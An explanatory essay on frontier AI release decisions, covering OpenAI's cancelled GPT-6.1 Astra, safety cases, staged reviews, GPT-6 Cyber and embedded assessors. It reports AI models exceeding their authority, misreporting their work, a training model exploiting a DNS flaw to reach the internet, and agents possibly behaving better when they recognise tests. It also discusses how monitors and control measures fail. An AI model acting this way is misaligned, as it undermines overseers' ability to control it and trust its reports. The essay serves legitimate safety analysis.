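Cancelling Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI commercially. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that before OpenAI released another Astra model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a general index. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as publicity, but pointed out that investors had been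 reacting badly to news about model safety. The commercial harm makes OpenAI's explanation for the cancellation more believable, but doesn't confirm it.

### What became of the model

OpenAI kept the base model for further training and planned to investigate what had caused the faults. It continued to release other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra in late October. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), which may well share GPT-6.1 Astra's base.

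GPT-6.2 Astra was more dangerous than its released predecessor in at least one respect. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with High capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, extended its monitoring, and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI gave the same cybersecurity and biology ratings to GPT-6.2 Sol, an everyday model that costs a quarter as much per token, 11 weeks after Astra became the company's first Critical model.

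OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with the models' gains in professional work, science and cost. An outsider would need results for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests of scope and honesty to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the earlier model's faults.

### Meta and Google

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). At the end of the month, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but restricted initial access, also citing safety.

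| Model | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled the release and kept the base model | Exceeding its authority and reporting poorly on its work |
| Meta's Muse model | Delayed the release | Safety and security concerns |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted initial access | Safety concerns |

OpenAI's reason is specific enough to test a later model against. The phrase "safety concerns" could refer to anything from a weak classifier to a model that attacks other companies.

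The reason for withholding a model also affects which risk treatment makes sense. Restricting access works well against misuse, but it would have helped less with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults could harm honest customers. A small trial would still have limited the number of accidents, but the model itself needed more work.

### What a safety case contains

Outsiders have had to reconstruct these decisions from interviews and short statements. In a safety case, the developer sets out its reasoning so that others can check it.

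*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case still needs a criterion for what risk is acceptable. The proposal defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks. A case for a trial with 50 companies therefore doesn't automatically justify a public launch. The proposal covers companies that build frontier models, not those that build products on them, although a customer can change the risk considerably by giving a model access to its payment system.

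The figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to offer a coding agent to 500 companies for six months and expects them to give it two million tasks. The developer is worried about serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data or using a stolen password, and will accept an expected total of no more than two over the six months.

| Part | Purpose | In this example |
|---|---|---|
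| Claim | Defines what is safe, where and for how long | The agent will cause at most two serious unauthorised actions, on average, at these companies in six months |
| Argument | Connects the evidence to the claim | The agent rarely attempts such actions, and a monitor stops nearly all attempts |
| Evidence | Supports each step of the argument | The agent made no attempts in 30,000 simulated tasks, and the monitor stopped all 600 attempts that staff staged |
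| Assumptions | State what must be true for the evidence to apply | Customers' tasks resemble the simulated ones, the agent does not behave better in tests, and real attempts are as easy to detect as staged ones |
| Objections | Look for ways the argument could fail | The agent may have recognised the simulations, and the staged attempts may have been too obvious |
| Overturning conditions | Commit the developer to reopen the decision | The monitor records too many attempts, an attempt gets past it, or the developer changes the agent |

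With no attempts in 30,000 tasks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about one in 10,000. Two million tasks would then produce up to 200 attempts. By the same reasoning, the monitor misses at most about 0.5% of attempts. At those rates, one action would get through (200 × 0.005), which is half the limit.

The objections could change this result. If the agent behaved better because it recognised the simulations, it might make ten times as many attempts in real work, and ten would get through. Ten would also get through if the monitor misses 5% of real attempts instead of 0.5%. If both problems occur, 100 would get through, far above the limit.

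The developer could collect better evidence, for example by building its tests from recorded conversations that are harder to tell from real work. It could also make a narrower claim that covers only a release to 50 companies, which would bring about 33,000 tasks in one month. Even if attempts were ten times as frequent and the monitor missed 5% of them, fewer than two of about 33 attempts would get through. The evidence supports this small release, but not the larger one the developer wanted.

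The small release would then test the safety case. If the original estimates were right, the monitor should record no more than about three attempts in the month, and the chance of any getting through should be about one in 60. The developer could promise to suspend the agent if the monitor records more than ten attempts or if even one gets through. It should set these limits before the launch. It would also have to revise the safety case before giving the agent new tools, because the earlier tests would not cover the changed system.

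### An objection from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to relying on clean test results, and the same objection can be made to this example. A safety engineer would also want to know why the agent stays within its limits, including which behaviour the training rewarded and what the developer did about failures in earlier versions.

OpenAI's tests revealed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company still had to find out what had caused them. If a developer retrains a model without understanding the cause, the next version may pass the same tests but fail in a situation that nobody tested. If the developer knows that one part of the training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any means, it can change that part and check whether the behaviour changes.

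The people who write a safety case usually want the launch to go ahead, so someone with no stake in the launch should write the objections and have enough access to test them.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI partly adopted the engineers' view on the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

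Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring complexity that developers did not foresee. It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This describes the difficulty fairly, but it also means that OpenAI has not committed to producing full safety cases.

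A recent incident showed why a developer can't wait until release to manage a model's risks. On 20 September, an OpenAI model that was still in training and unavailable to customers exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

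A safety case for training can also provide evidence for the later decision to deploy, since it would record what the developer rewarded and which failures it investigated. It can't replace a safety case for deployment, because a model may be safe enough to train on computers with no internet connection and still be unsafe once customers connect it to their email.

### A review before each stage

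On 18 November, OpenAI described how it now manages risk in three stages, with a safety review before a model can advance from one stage to the next. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
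| Internal use | Broader internet access, workplace messages, company code and internal systems | The model's own good behaviour, technical controls and real-time monitoring |
| External release | Customers' work and the systems they connect | The model's own good behaviour, technical controls and monitoring |

Relying on isolation during research makes sense because staff don't yet know how the model behaves. OpenAI tests the isolation against realistic opponents by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. It has also built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

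Internal use greatly increases risk, because an agent with access to workplace messages and code could leak secrets or damage systems. OpenAI reviews the model before internal use, which addresses one of the main gaps in rules that apply only to public releases. The review before external release can then use evidence from employees' work with the model, though customers may give it different tasks.

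OpenAI's account is less clear about who makes the judgement. It says that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions and that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions can go ahead without the group's review. "Sufficient" is as open to interpretation here as in the Preparedness Framework.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra intended only for vetted users doing authorised security work. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, the same rating as Astra, and offered it through Daybreak Red, a stricter programme than the one for ordinary defenders.

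According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, a company must prove its identity, accept limits on how it uses the model and who else may use it, and let OpenAI assess its security practices. Its staff must use managed devices and more than one form of identification. Individual researchers need an invitation, a check of their professional background, a legal declaration and a physical security key. These measures address the risk that someone steals a vetted account, which ordinary identity checks at sign-up would not prevent.

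OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack decoy systems outside its assignment.

| Model | Attacked the decoy without explicit safety instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% |

GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero with safety instructions. This is reassuring about a common kind of shortcut, but GPT-6 Astra had also scored well on decoys before AISI found in a different test that it would attack outside software developers.

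GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 of Irregular's attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved eight. On a harder set of 288 challenges, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 and Astra 96, and GPT-6 Cyber could not defeat fully hardened targets. The specialised model was therefore not clearly more capable than Astra in every respect. Much of the difference in risk presumably comes from how much of the models' capability each customer is allowed to use.

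IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists further safeguards, including monitors for cyber tasks, checks that the model's actions match the user's authorisation, and limits on requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure. According to the article, independent verification of OpenAI's claims was limited.

The case for release depends heavily on the benefit to defenders. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. So many discoveries could create a backlog of repairs, as happened with Anthropic's partners.

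These documents explain the residual risk better than a statement that access is restricted would. They describe who gets the model, what those people must do, and how the model behaves outside its assignment. They don't estimate how often somebody will take over an account, or how much harm that person could do before OpenAI noticed.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and Altman then pledged to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations.

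| Organisation | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

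Apollo's work comes closest to an independent review of a safety case. Its team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's intentions, that strong tests do not bring this out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. If Apollo refutes the fourth claim, the evidence for the third also weakens, because OpenAI might have missed any attempts.

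*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Zvi, sets out the rules for what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its report. It can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

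These protections are useful, but the assessors have much narrower access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to the NPR report that includes her comments, carried by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

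Zvi welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more.

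Transluce's second assessment may matter most for deployment decisions. OpenAI and Transluce intend it to begin in early 2027, last about eight weeks, and include information on how test results inform release decisions. An assessor could then check whether a bad result had affected a launch.

### Access to evidence and power to stop a release

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the accord on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. An auditor who found that a company had ignored its own rules would have no legal power to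 delay a model.

California's and New York's frontier model laws don't limit how much risk a developer may accept, so state prosecutors have turned to the courts. In November, California sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Florida's attorney general, who had sued in June, asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

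| Outside body | Access to evidence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Selected models, data, records and staff | None; they investigate and report |
| Auditors under the accord | The company's safety controls | None in law |
| State courts | Whatever the parties produce in a case | Yes, if a judge grants an order |
| US Commerce Department | In June, a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | Used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users |

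Jackson thought OpenAI had probably been right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but he objected to a private company making that decision. Even if OpenAI behaved responsibly, a competitor with more to gain from a launch might not. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 shows what can go wrong when a government can intervene but has no agreed standard for doing so. The embedded assessors, by contrast, may learn a great deal about a dangerous model and still be able to do no more than publish a report after its release. Florida's request would link assessment to the power to intervene by making outside checks a condition of deployment, but the court would still have to decide what a model must do to pass.
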